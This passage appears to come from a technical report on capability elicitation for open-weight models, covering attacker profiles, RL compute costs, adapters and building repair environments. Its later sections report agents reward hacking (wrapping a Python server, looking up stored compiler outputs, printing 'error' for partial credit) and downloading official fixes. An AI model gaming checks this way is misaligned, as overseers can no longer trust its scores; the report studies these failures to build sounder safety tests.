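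The table compares four outsiders. Its figures are illustrative.

| Outsider | People and time | Compute budget | Data | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One person, a few weeks of evenings | Up to $1,000 | Public datasets and other people's modified models | A consumer subscription |
| Research group | Five people, six months | $10,000 to $100,000 | Public data and tasks the group writes itself | Paid access, enough to write and grade tasks |
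| Funded start-up | Twenty people, a year or more | $1 million to $10 million | Private data and paid experts | Paid access on a large scale |
| State | Hundreds of people, several years | No practical limit | Secret data and working specialists | Possibly its own |

OpenAI assumed an attacker who has the start-up's compute budget and could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The second assumption is sensible because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from the release. It excludes the states with the strongest AI programmes, but many other states are no more capable than a start-up.

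The harder case is METR's example of a biology start-up that makes a model more skilled without meaning any harm. A later attacker, perhaps with a hobbyist's budget, then only has to remove that model's refusals. METR had asked OpenAI to state its assumptions about outsiders with few resources, but OpenAI's published answer describes a single attacker with many resources.

A better description would therefore include what others are likely to have built and published before the attacker starts. The tester would imitate the most capable group that could plausibly publish its version of the model, whatever that group's motives. For a popular open-weight model, this is probably the start-up. A test that imitates only a hobbyist would measure what happens in the first few weeks after release.

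### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm, already refers to the outsider's abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant part, Appendix 3.2. A company that signs the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least as good as the state of the art, match what potential misuse actors could manage, and fit the way people are expected to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompt engineering.

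The Code defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". It also names the developer's release strategy and the ease of removing a model's guardrails as possible sources of risk. Together, these passages make it hard to justify testing an open-weight model only in its released form.

The Code's glossary has no entry for misuse actors, however, so a developer has considerable freedom in choosing one. The closest entry covers "non-state external threats" to the developer's own security, described as the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The definition doesn't require elicitation to match this team, but a developer could use the team as a model. Because the €1 million covers the whole operation, the team would have less to spend on GPUs than OpenAI's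 attacker.

The Code also has limited reach. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's rules on systemic risk, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Some developers of open-weight models may not be among those companies.

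Developers' own policies are no more specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to avoid underestimating a model's full capabilities as a common feature, but a company can have that intention without specifying which outsider's budget its tests should match.

### What eight GPU-hours bought

Wei and colleagues studied the cheap end of the range. They asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, for less than $36. Their agent combined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with an existing scaffold. They tested it on 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high school students, and it initially solved 58 per cent in one attempt. The best method raised this score by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to above 81 per cent.

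That method involved no training. After each failed attempt, the model rewrote its own instructions based on what had gone wrong and tried again. Allowing more attempts or more steps per attempt also helped considerably. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of these methods because it compares several attempts with one. But an attacker working on a local copy of a program can keep retrying. For live systems, where an attacker may have only one chance, Wei and colleagues count only the first attempt.

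They also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts. After five passes over these, the model did better on challenges it had not seen. After ten, its first attempts at the practice challenges improved further, but its attempts were more alike, so extra ones helped less. Training also used up the budget quickly because the attacker had to collect practice challenges and then compare several trained versions.

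An evaluation that gives a trained model one attempt with fixed instructions may therefore underestimate even a hobbyist. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped. The description of the outsider should therefore include a budget for using the model as well as training it. Because the study did not include reinforcement learning, it provides little evidence about larger training budgets.

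### Counting the operations

The compute needed for a reinforcement learning run depends mainly on N, the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D, the total number of tokens in all the rollouts.

To generate a token, the model performs two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Generating rollouts totaling D tokens with N active parameters therefore takes about 2ND operations. To update the weights, the training program runs the same tokens through the model again, which takes another 2ND, then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight affected the result, which takes about 4ND. The update therefore takes about 6ND and the whole run about 8ND.

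Consider a software repair run on a model the size of Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters. Each update uses 64 bugs with eight attempts at each, an average attempt is 50,000 tokens long, and the run lasts for 500 updates:

D = 500 × 64 × 8 × 50,000 = 12.8 billion tokens

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, but real programs run much slower than that. Generation is especially inefficient because the model writes one token at a time and the GPU spends most of each step fetching weights from memory. The update is faster because the program can process whole rollouts at once. The example assumes generation runs at 10 per cent of the GPU's top speed and the update at 30 per cent.

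| Stage | Operations | Share of top speed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts (2ND) | 1.05 × 10^21 | 10% | about 2,900 |
| Updating the weights (6ND) | 3.15 × 10^21 | 30% | about 2,900 |
| Whole run (8ND) | 4.2 × 10^21 | | about 5,800 |

These shares matter as much as the model's size. If generation reached only 5 per cent of top speed, it would take twice as long, and the run would need about 8,700 GPU-hours.

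EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rental prices for 28 November of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $6.88 an hour for an H200, which is equally fast at calculation but has more memory. At those prices, the run would cost about $17,000 on H100s or $40,000 on H200s.

The price also depends on the seller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud company AWS charged $5.97 for reserved H100s that month, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). At that rate the run would cost about $35,000.

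Prices can also change a lot in a short time. The H200 price rose by 14.7 per cent in the last week of EconoTimes' figures. An outsider's budget given only in dollars will be out of date within months, so it helps to give the number of operations or GPU-hours too.

At the bottom of OpenAI's seven-figure range, $1 million would pay for about 58 such runs on H100s or 25 on H200s. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. At November's H100 price, that would cost less than $300,000, so OpenAI's imagined attacker could afford far more than a light adjustment to the model. The hobbyist's $1,000 buys about 340 H100-hours, or 6 per cent of the example run.

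### Why real projects cost more

The calculation covers one successful run with the right settings, but a team has to find those settings first. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and their largest single run took 100,000. Outsiders can use their published recipe to skip some of this work, but settings that suit mathematics problems may not suit an agent with a terminal.

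Some runs also fail late. Several designs that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. In the example, a team could have used more than half of the run's compute before discovering the problem.

When every rollout in a group fails, the group uses compute but the model learns nothing from it. The untrained Qwen model failed all ten attempts on 69 per cent of the test tasks. If the training tasks were equally hard for it, a team that wanted 64 useful bugs in every update would have to try about 206, and generation would take about 9,400 GPU-hours instead of 2,900. The waste should shrink as the model improves, although some tasks will then become too easy. Khatri and colleagues stop using a problem once the model solves it at least 90 per cent of the time.

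An agent that works for hours might write and read 500,000 tokens per attempt, which would raise the compute for the example run at least tenfold, to about 58,000 GPU-hours. The true figure would be higher, because 8ND leaves out the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the attempt. If the software doesn't keep intermediate results in memory between commands, the model must also reprocess the whole history each time a tool returns something.

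Agents also leave GPUs idle. While a test suite runs for ten minutes, the GPU can only do useful work if the software gives it other attempts to continue. One slow attempt can delay an entire update. Khatri and colleagues reduced such delays by letting some GPUs keep generating while others updated the weights. This reached about the same final score with much less compute, but their models only had to reason and answer, without waiting for tools.

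Measuring progress also takes compute. In their standard set-up, Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 updates on 1,000 held-out problems, generating 16 answers to each. That makes 16,000 test answers for every 76,800 training answers, which increases the number of answers generated by about a fifth.

A tester might reasonably budget five to ten times the cost of the final run for compute, or roughly $85,000 to $400,000 in this example. Wages and the cost of building the environments are extra. Most hobbyists could not afford this, but a start-up easily could.

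### The memory barrier

A team also needs enough GPUs at the same time to hold the whole model. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token, and this smaller number determines the computing time. In each expert layer, the model sends a token to 6 of 256 specialised parts, called experts, plus 2 that every token uses. Other tokens need other experts, so all 975 billion parameters have to stay in memory.

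Running the model takes two bytes per parameter at its normal precision. Thinking Machines says this requires at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory, for which 16 H200s are enough. Ordinary full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

| What the program stores for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight | 2 |
| Its gradient, the direction in which to change it | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 |
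| Two running averages of past gradients | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

For 975 billion parameters, this comes to 15.6 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* (2026), so the team would need 111 of them. In practice, it would rent 14 machines with eight GPUs each, or 112 GPUs. That leaves almost no room for activations, the intermediate results kept during an update, or for separate copies of the model to generate rollouts.

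If those 112 GPUs worked as efficiently as the example assumes, they would finish the 5,800 GPU-hours in a little over two days. The rent is affordable, but the team has to find 14 machines with fast connections between them and make the training software work across all of them. In early 2026 that was difficult even for well-funded companies. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compares the search for GPUs to booking tickets on the last flight out, with high prices and almost nothing available. Hosted training services remove much of this barrier because the customer doesn't have to assemble a cluster.

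Smaller models need much less hardware. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters needs 1.92 terabytes, which fits on 14 H200s, or two machines. A tester who imitates the same research group for both models might therefore allow full training for the smaller one but only a less memory-intensive method for Inkling.

### Low-rank adapters

The usual cheaper method is a low-rank adapter, often called LoRA. The program leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the new model uses

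W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as W, but together they contain far fewer numbers. For a W of 8,192 by 8,192, full training adjusts about 67 million weights. With a rank of 32, meaning that B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the adapter has about 524,000, or less than 1 per cent as many.

The program needs gradients and running averages only for the adapter. Inkling's frozen weights take 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each, and an adapter with 1 per cent as many parameters, at 16 bytes each, adds about 0.16 terabytes. The total of 2.1 terabytes just fits on 16 H200s, though a team would probably want a third eight-GPU machine to leave room for activations. Thinking Machines also distributes a compressed version of the weights that needs only about 600 gigabytes to run, so the cluster could be smaller if the team has software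 that can train an adapter on top of that version.

Adapters save less computing time than memory. The model still has to generate every rollout in full. The compute for updates falls from about 6ND to 4ND because the program no longer calculates gradients for the frozen weights. This cuts the example run from about 5,800 GPU-hours to 4,900.

In exchange, the adapter limits how the model can change. This may matter little when the reward is only pass or fail, since each attempt's score then carries at most one bit of information. The scores from all 256,000 attempts in the example run would fit in 32 kilobytes, and the adapter has billions of parameters in which to store that information. An adapter is more likely to fall short when the outsider wants the model to learn from many new documents or long expert demonstrations, which contain much more information. It should therefore be a better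 substitute for full training when the model needs to learn to use a terminal than when it needs specialist knowledge.

An evaluator who uses an adapter to imitate a start-up should check that the adapter does about as well as full training, because the start-up could afford full training. One way is to train a smaller model from the same family by both methods. If the fully trained version scores clearly higher, the adapter result for the large model is probably too low.

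### How returns flatten

The outsider's budget sets an upper limit on the tester's spending, but the tester may not need to use all of it. Scores in reinforcement learning tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. Khatri and colleagues describe this with a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after using compute C. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

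A hypothetical repair agent starts at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent, a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. Khatri and colleagues found a B close to 2 for their recipe in one set of experiments.

| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.0% |
| 2,000 | 40.0% |
| 4,000 | 52.0% |
| 8,000 | 57.6% |
| 16,000 | 59.4% |

Going from 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours adds 12 points. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 costs four times as much and adds less than two.

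The curve is useful because a tester can fit it before the run ends. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed the forecast closely. They also successfully predicted the score of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. From three identical runs, they estimated a margin of error of about two percentage points for the ceiling. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the early part of a run predicts the rest poorly, so a tester who stops there may see only the slow start.

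How much precision the tester needs depends on the decision. If the repair agent would cause concern only at 75 per cent, a ceiling of 60 per cent with an error of two points is reassuring, and there is little reason to run the last doubling of compute. If the threshold is 58 per cent, the agent is just below it after 8,000 GPU-hours and above it after 16,000, so the tester has to use as much compute as the outsider could, or at least report the forecast for that amount of compute alongside the measured score.

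Each ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of training data and recipe. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. This reduced a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights, which had been calculating slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In the imaginary example, no amount of extra training would produce a similar nine-point gain from a score of 57.6. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, although both slowed progress at the start.

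So a tester who has reached the flat part of the curve should usually spend the remaining money on a different recipe or better tasks. Short trials can be misleading, since some methods that do well on a small budget do worse than others on a large one. Khatri and colleagues compare the fitted curves of different methods instead of their early scores. For the same reason, an early checkpoint from a long run is only a rough guide to what a hobbyist could achieve, because a hobbyist would choose settings that improve the model quickly.

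The same flattening can limit how much an outsider improves a model that its developer has already trained heavily. If the outsider trains it on the same kinds of task with a similar recipe, the model may already be near its ceiling. On a new kind of task, it can start from a low score and have more room to improve.

The numbers in these curves should not be used as a guide to training agents, because Khatri and colleagues studied mathematics and some programming problems that the model answers in one go, and left tasks with many steps to future work. They also measured progress mainly on problems similar to the training set. Their longest run used newer GB200 processors, which *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed at $10.58 an hour, a rate due for revision in October 2026. At that price the run would cost about $1.06 million, so an attacker with a seven-figure budget might be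 able to afford only one. A tester training an agent will have to fit a new curve, and should continue at least one run well past the point where the forecast was made to see whether it holds.

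## Building the training tasks, environments and rewards

The example run in the previous section needed 64 bugs for each of 500 updates. If the run uses each bug four times, the tester has to supply 8,000 bugs, each with a computer for the model to work on and a program to score the result. Preparing them can take longer than the training run and sometimes costs more.

### Building one environment

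The library in the first section misreads dates written in the European order. Suppose its developers later fixed the fault in a pull request (a proposed change to the code), which the maintainers accepted. The change repaired one function and added new tests. To turn this history into a training task, the builder copies the project as it stood just before the change, gives the agent the original bug report, and sets aside the repair and the new tests.

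The old code runs only with the right versions of Python and every library it uses. The builder packs these into a container, which works like a small sealed computer that starts in the same state every time. Many projects fail at this step. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used an automated recipe that picked a Python version from the year of the code, installed the listed libraries and added missing ones as errors appeared. It produced working containers for 3,846 of 6,380 tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent that reads the project's files, tries to install everything and responds to the errors. It succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with one try per project. In a smaller trial, the success rate rose from 27 per cent with one try to 63 per cent with ten.

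The agent also needs the tools described in the first section, to run commands, edit files and submit its work.

The builder makes the scorer by running the project's tests on the old code and again with the developers' repair in place. The new tests must fail on the old code and pass after the repair, and the older tests that passed before must still pass. During training, an agent earns a reward of 1 only if its own repair produces the same test results, which shows that it fixed the reported fault without breaking anything the tests cover. The new tests stay outside the sandbox until the agent submits, because otherwise it could open the file and copy the expected dates.

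Some tests pass or fail at random, so Badertdinov and colleagues ran every task three times and dropped those with inconsistent results. The Chinese company Xiaomi ran its tasks eight times, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its account of training two large open-weight models.

Finally, the builder limits the computing resources, time and tokens available for each attempt. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave each container four processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, and stopped each attempt after 300 steps. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) allows 45 minutes for a project's tests to run. A small repair like the date bug might get 30 minutes and 100,000 tokens. The builder also has to decide how to score an attempt that runs out of time. Scoring the files as they stand gives credit to an agent that fixed the fault but forgot to submit, whereas giving it zero teaches it to finish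 on time.

A working environment can still contain a bad task. If the hidden tests call a function named `parse_eu` but that name isn't in the bug report, an agent can fix the bug correctly and still score zero. Badertdinov and colleagues labelled tasks with such flaws and compared them with clean ones. Given three attempts, Google's Gemini solved 34 per cent of the clean tasks and 4 per cent of the flawed ones. Other tasks are too easy. Fu and colleagues show a bug report that includes the file name and the exact text to change.

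Xiaomi looks for these problems by having an agent attempt each task four times. A second agent reads the attempts and judges whether each repair is correct. If it approves a repair that failed the tests, the tests may be too strict, and if it rejects one that passed, they may be too loose.

Very little of the raw material ends up as usable tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks, or about one task for every 920 pull requests. Most of the pull requests had no tests or no matching bug report. Of the 583,809 that reached the container stage, 7 per cent produced a working task.

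### From fixing bugs to working alone

A model trained only on short repairs gets little practice at planning, waiting or starting again, so a tester who wants to measure general autonomy needs other tasks too. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, mostly as a team of up to nine agents. Their longer tasks include rebuilding a whole program, such as a database engine or a compiler, in another programming language. They limited attempts to two hours at first, then steadily raised the limit to just over five. Xiaomi makes long tasks out of ordinary ones by having agents add requirements, link the program's parts and write tests for the combined result.

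Recovering from errors is a separate skill. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with finished versions of the same models. After a failed test, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went on to make a valid new edit 32 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the finished version. The two versions used different scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. A builder can give a model practice at recovering by choosing bugs whose obvious fix fails. For example, swapping the day and the month would satisfy the person who reported the date bug but break an older test for American dates.

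Training time management requires tasks with limited time. Zarov and colleagues count only the reward that agents earn before the deadline, so slow work lowers their score. Adding a visible clock to the earlier example of a 40-minute test suite could do the same on a smaller scale.

*ToolVerse* (2026) describes more than 400 environments where agents can practice using many tools, with 5 to 20 in each. Xiaomi has agents write local imitations of office software and fill them with files and records. Real online services would work less well because they change, limit the number of requests and are hard to reset after each attempt.

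Xiaomi also varies the scaffold. It built small scaffolds with interchangeable parts rather than training on full commercial ones, partly because commercial scaffolds contain many instructions that the reward does not measure, and a model could learn to ignore those instructions. A tester could vary the scaffold with little effort by changing how the edit command works, what the error messages look like and how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context.

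### Why difficulty has to fit the model

The training described earlier needs groups that contain both successes and failures. If p is the success rate on a task and G is the number of attempts, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability of total failure as (1 − p)^G and of total success as p^G. The chance of a useful, mixed group is therefore

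1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

At a success rate of 1 per cent, eight attempts include at least one success only 7.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^8).

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 16 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
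| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

Larger groups of attempts make hard tasks usable for training, but 64 attempts take eight times as much compute as eight. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted tasks to have a success rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

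Groups without a signal also shrink the update if the training program averages over the whole batch. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40 per cent of the batch carried no signal, so averaging this way would shrink the update by about 40 per cent. Most large projects filter out these groups, which restores the size of the update.

### The ASAP study and choosing tasks

Qin and colleagues' data show that an average success rate is a poor guide to how many tasks are useful. Their method, ASAP, lets a base model work as an agent without further training. It presents the task as a log for the model to continue, with the first three steps copied from another model's attempt. If the model repeats itself or submits without changing anything, it gets one hint.

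Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified eight times and succeeded in 7.38 per cent of attempts. It solved 24.2 per cent of the tasks at least once. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.0738)^8 = 45.8 per cent of them at least once.

The last column below shows a hypothetical collection in which the model has a 30 per cent chance of success on each task in one quarter of the collection and no chance on the rest.

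| Attempts | Tasks solved at least once | If all tasks were equally hard | If a quarter had a 30% success rate and the rest 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 24.2% | 45.8% | 23.6% |

The imaginary collection matches the real scores quite well, though the real tasks must vary more in difficulty. The real score also rises a little faster between four and eight attempts, which suggests that some of the unsolved tasks are very hard but not impossible. Still, the model evidently had a fair chance of solving a minority of the tasks and almost no chance of solving the rest.

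A tester who knew only the average solve rate would expect 229 of the 500 tasks to produce a mixed group, with both successes and failures among the eight attempts. The actual number was 121, which is every task the model solved at least once, since it solved none in all eight attempts. To get 64 useful bugs for an update from similar tasks, the tester would have to try about 264 bugs, rather than the 140 the average implies.

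Better models have the opposite problem, because they solve more of the tasks on every attempt. Qwen3.5-9B-Base solved 233 tasks at least once and 16 every time, leaving 217 that produced mixed groups. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 281 at least once but 67 every time, leaving 214. The larger model therefore had no more useful tasks than the smaller one, although it succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts instead of 22 per cent.

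The pattern also appears in models other than base models. In a trial by Badertdinov and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b solved 8.8 per cent of 300 tasks per attempt and 14.3 per cent within three attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved 24.1 per cent within three attempts.

The tester should therefore run the candidate model several times on every possible training task and count the mixed groups, because another model's results are only a rough guide. SWE-bench Verified should stay out of training because testers use it to measure the result. ASAP also started the base models with three copied steps. Without those steps, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fell from 33 to 24 per cent on a sample of 100 tasks, so real training from a base model would begin with fewer useful tasks than these figures suggest.

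Eight failed attempts are too few to justify discarding a task. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all eight about two times in three, and a task it cannot solve today may become learnable as the model improves. It makes sense to set the failed tasks aside and retry them later, after checking that a person or another system can solve them.

### Getting a signal from tasks that are too hard

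One remedy is to train on demonstrations first. Qin and colleagues trained four of their base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them in an ordinary scaffold. Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate per attempt rose from 7.4 to 19.6 per cent, and it solved more tasks in three attempts (31.8 per cent) than it had in eight before the training. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained only three points, so demonstrations seem to help weak agents most.

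The demonstrations can come from the model's own successes, as in the first section's Qwen experiment, or from a stronger model. Zarov and colleagues used 38,374 examples from Z.AI's GLM-5.2. They kept the number small by industry standards so that the model would explore for itself. A safety tester should use a stronger model only if the imagined outsider could also use one.

The tester can also start with easier tasks. Zarov and colleagues try every task once, then return most often to those whose latest group had the largest differences in reward. A hard task can become easier if the agent starts partway through. For reasoning problems, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) supplies the beginning of a known solution and adjusts how much is given. For the date bug, the tester could name the faulty function at first and remove the hint once the agent succeeds regularly.

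Partial credit gives a signal even when no attempt succeeds. Suppose ten new tests check a repair. Of eight attempts, seven pass three tests each and one passes six. With pass-or-fail scoring, all eight get a reward of zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the best attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38.

These values are identical to those for one full success among eight attempts, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Training therefore reinforces a half-finished repair as strongly as it would a complete one. A bonus for passing every test would still help when some attempts are complete and others nearly complete. The builder should also give partial credit only for tests that fail on the old code, or an agent could earn points without doing anything.

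### Public collections and their licences

Anyone can now download tens of thousands of software repair tasks. The table gives the size of the main public collections. Most of the figures come from a comparison by Fu and colleagues, who created the OpenSWE collection.

| Collection | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | Real repairs in 11 repositories |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,600 | Synthetic tasks from 10 repositories |
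| Scale-SWE (public part) | 20,200 | Real repairs in 1,200 repositories |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 with ready-made containers, and more than 120,000 with instructions for building one | Real repairs in 20 programming languages |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | Real repairs in 12,800 Python repositories |

The 120,000 extra tasks in SWE-rebench V2 are less reliable. An AI model wrote the problem descriptions from the finished repairs, and in a check of 509 similar tasks, 23 per cent of the descriptions revealed some of the solution.

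For other kinds of work, Prime Intellect advertises more than 2,500 environments from its users, along with rented sandboxes and training (*Own Your Intelligence*). The company's library for building environments has the permissive MIT licence (Brown, 2026, *verifiers 0.4.1*). Xiaomi has published environments, its training software and a small model to try them on.

Licences deserve more attention than they usually get, because a repair environment contains a copy of somebody's program. Badertdinov and colleagues used only repositories with permissive licences. Fu and colleagues describe filters for popularity, language, bug reports and code changes, but none for licences. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a collection in which agents recreate existing applications, includes programs under the GPL, which places conditions on redistributing them. The collection lists a separate licence for every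 task. An evaluator who only trains privately may have little to worry about, but one who wants to publish the environments has to check each program's licence.

Storage can be a problem too. The ready-made containers in SWE-rebench V2 take up 26 terabytes. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes spreading about 13,000 containers over several machines separate from the GPUs.

### What new environments cost

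Automated construction is cheap per task at a large scale. Fu and colleagues built 45,320 environments in about two weeks on 64 machines for $891,000, or $19.66 each. They spent another $576,000 running a model four times on each task and kept the roughly 9,000 of suitable difficulty, which brought the total cost to about $163 per environment kept.

Badertdinov and colleagues paid far less for AI assistance, about $1,900 for the whole collection, because they worked out the installation steps once per repository and reused them for every task from that repository. That excludes the cost of the 26,400 hours of machine time spent building containers.

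Custom tasks cost more because people have to write and check them. Barber and Denain's interviewees usually saw prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software engineering. SemiAnalysis reports that an imitation of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. One interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good imitation of a complex product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

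At these prices, 500 custom tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million, compared with $85,000 to $400,000 for compute in the previous section's example. Buying bad tasks to save money would be a false economy, though, because the compute spent on them is wasted. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that compute at $2,400 over a task's lifetime, but Mechanize sells expensive tasks and so benefits from a high estimate.

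There is less evidence on how long custom work takes. The interviewees said that a scorer rarely works the first time and that quality control is the main bottleneck. The two weeks for OpenSWE cover only the construction run, which began after Fu and colleagues had written and tested the software. An evaluator with a few weeks before a release will mostly have to use existing environments.

### What developers, evaluators and outsiders can get

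A developer has the environments it trained the model on and can add to them from its own work. Xiaomi uses coding requests from its employees and tasks from commercial suppliers. Large companies can also spend more. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. However, developers have difficulty finding tasks that are new to the model.

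An evaluator can use the public collections and its own tests for training tasks. Prime Intellect describes training environments and agent tests as "basically the same thing", since both consist of tasks, a scaffold and scoring rules. Old tests can therefore become training tasks, but the evaluator can't then use them to measure the result of training. Borrowing the developer's environments would help. A list of the public collections the developer has already used would be easier to get and would show which tasks are still new to the model.

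Outsiders start with the same public task collections as the evaluator and have much longer to add to them. Both large repair collections come with the software used to build them, which a company could run on its own private bug fixes to make more tasks. It could also buy ready-made tasks. The evaluator can match this only by building general environments in advance and reusing them for many models, which lowers the cost per release but gives the tasks more time to leak.

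### Rewards earned without doing the task

Agents often find ways to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Zarov and colleagues inspected their environments throughout training and fixed 305 problems in 114 software repositories. In 60 environments, the feedback to the agent included part of the reference answer, such as the names of the hidden tests.

The agents sometimes cheated in elaborate ways. One team had to write a database server in Rust and produced a small Rust program that started a Python server. Another team had to write a compiler, but it ran an existing compiler on the public test programs, stored the outputs in a table and looked them up during scoring. It scored 1,247, while the best attempt without cheating scored 289.

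Simpler tricks exploited partial credit. In a task to build a program that runs WebAssembly code, printing "error" for every input earned 75 per cent of the best honest score.

Two good warning signs are many attempts with exactly the same score and a sudden jump in the training score with no change on held-out tasks. On the WebAssembly task, 53 of the 225 attempts got the same score. Zarov and colleagues also reconstruct what the three best attempts in each environment built. Before training starts, the builder can submit an empty answer, a constant answer and the unchanged program, which should all score about zero.

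Reward hacking can distort a safety test in either direction. If the hacks also work on the held-out tasks, the model looks more capable than it is. If they work only in training, the model practises tricks instead of skills and its final score is too low. Reward hacking may also change the model's behaviour more widely. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that learned such tricks in coding environments later sabotaged other work. A tester measuring sabotage would then have trouble separating the candidate's own tendencies from the effects of a badly built environment.

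Faulty scoring can also punish good work. When a scorer crashes and returns a score of zero, the training program treats it as a real failure and makes whatever the agent did less likely. The attempt should be dropped or repeated.

### Answers found online or remembered

The correct answer to a software repair task is usually public, and the project's saved history may contain it. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included later versions of the code, where an agent could read the official repair. After they removed the history, agents downloaded the answer from the internet in 24 of 66 OpenSWE attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

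Some of these agents take the shortcuts a hurried programmer might. In one of Xiaomi's examples, an agent that had to repair the testing tool pytest installed a newer version and read the repaired code there.

Xiaomi removes later history, leftover files and network access, then has a separate agent search for remaining leaks until it finds none. Even so, Zarov and colleagues found the finished code in 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks they took from Xiaomi's release. Some tasks need to download software, so a complete network ban isn't always practical. Zarov and colleagues instead use a list of permitted addresses, which they tighten before the agent's first command.

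Downloads at least appear in the logs. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 attempts by base models and found that only 0.6 per cent tried to use the network and 0.07 per cent seemed to be looking for the answer. The rate was much higher among Zarov and colleagues' agents, which suggests that models learn to do this in training, although the two studies used different models and tasks. A clean log from the original model is therefore weak evidence about the trained one, and the tester has to keep checking.

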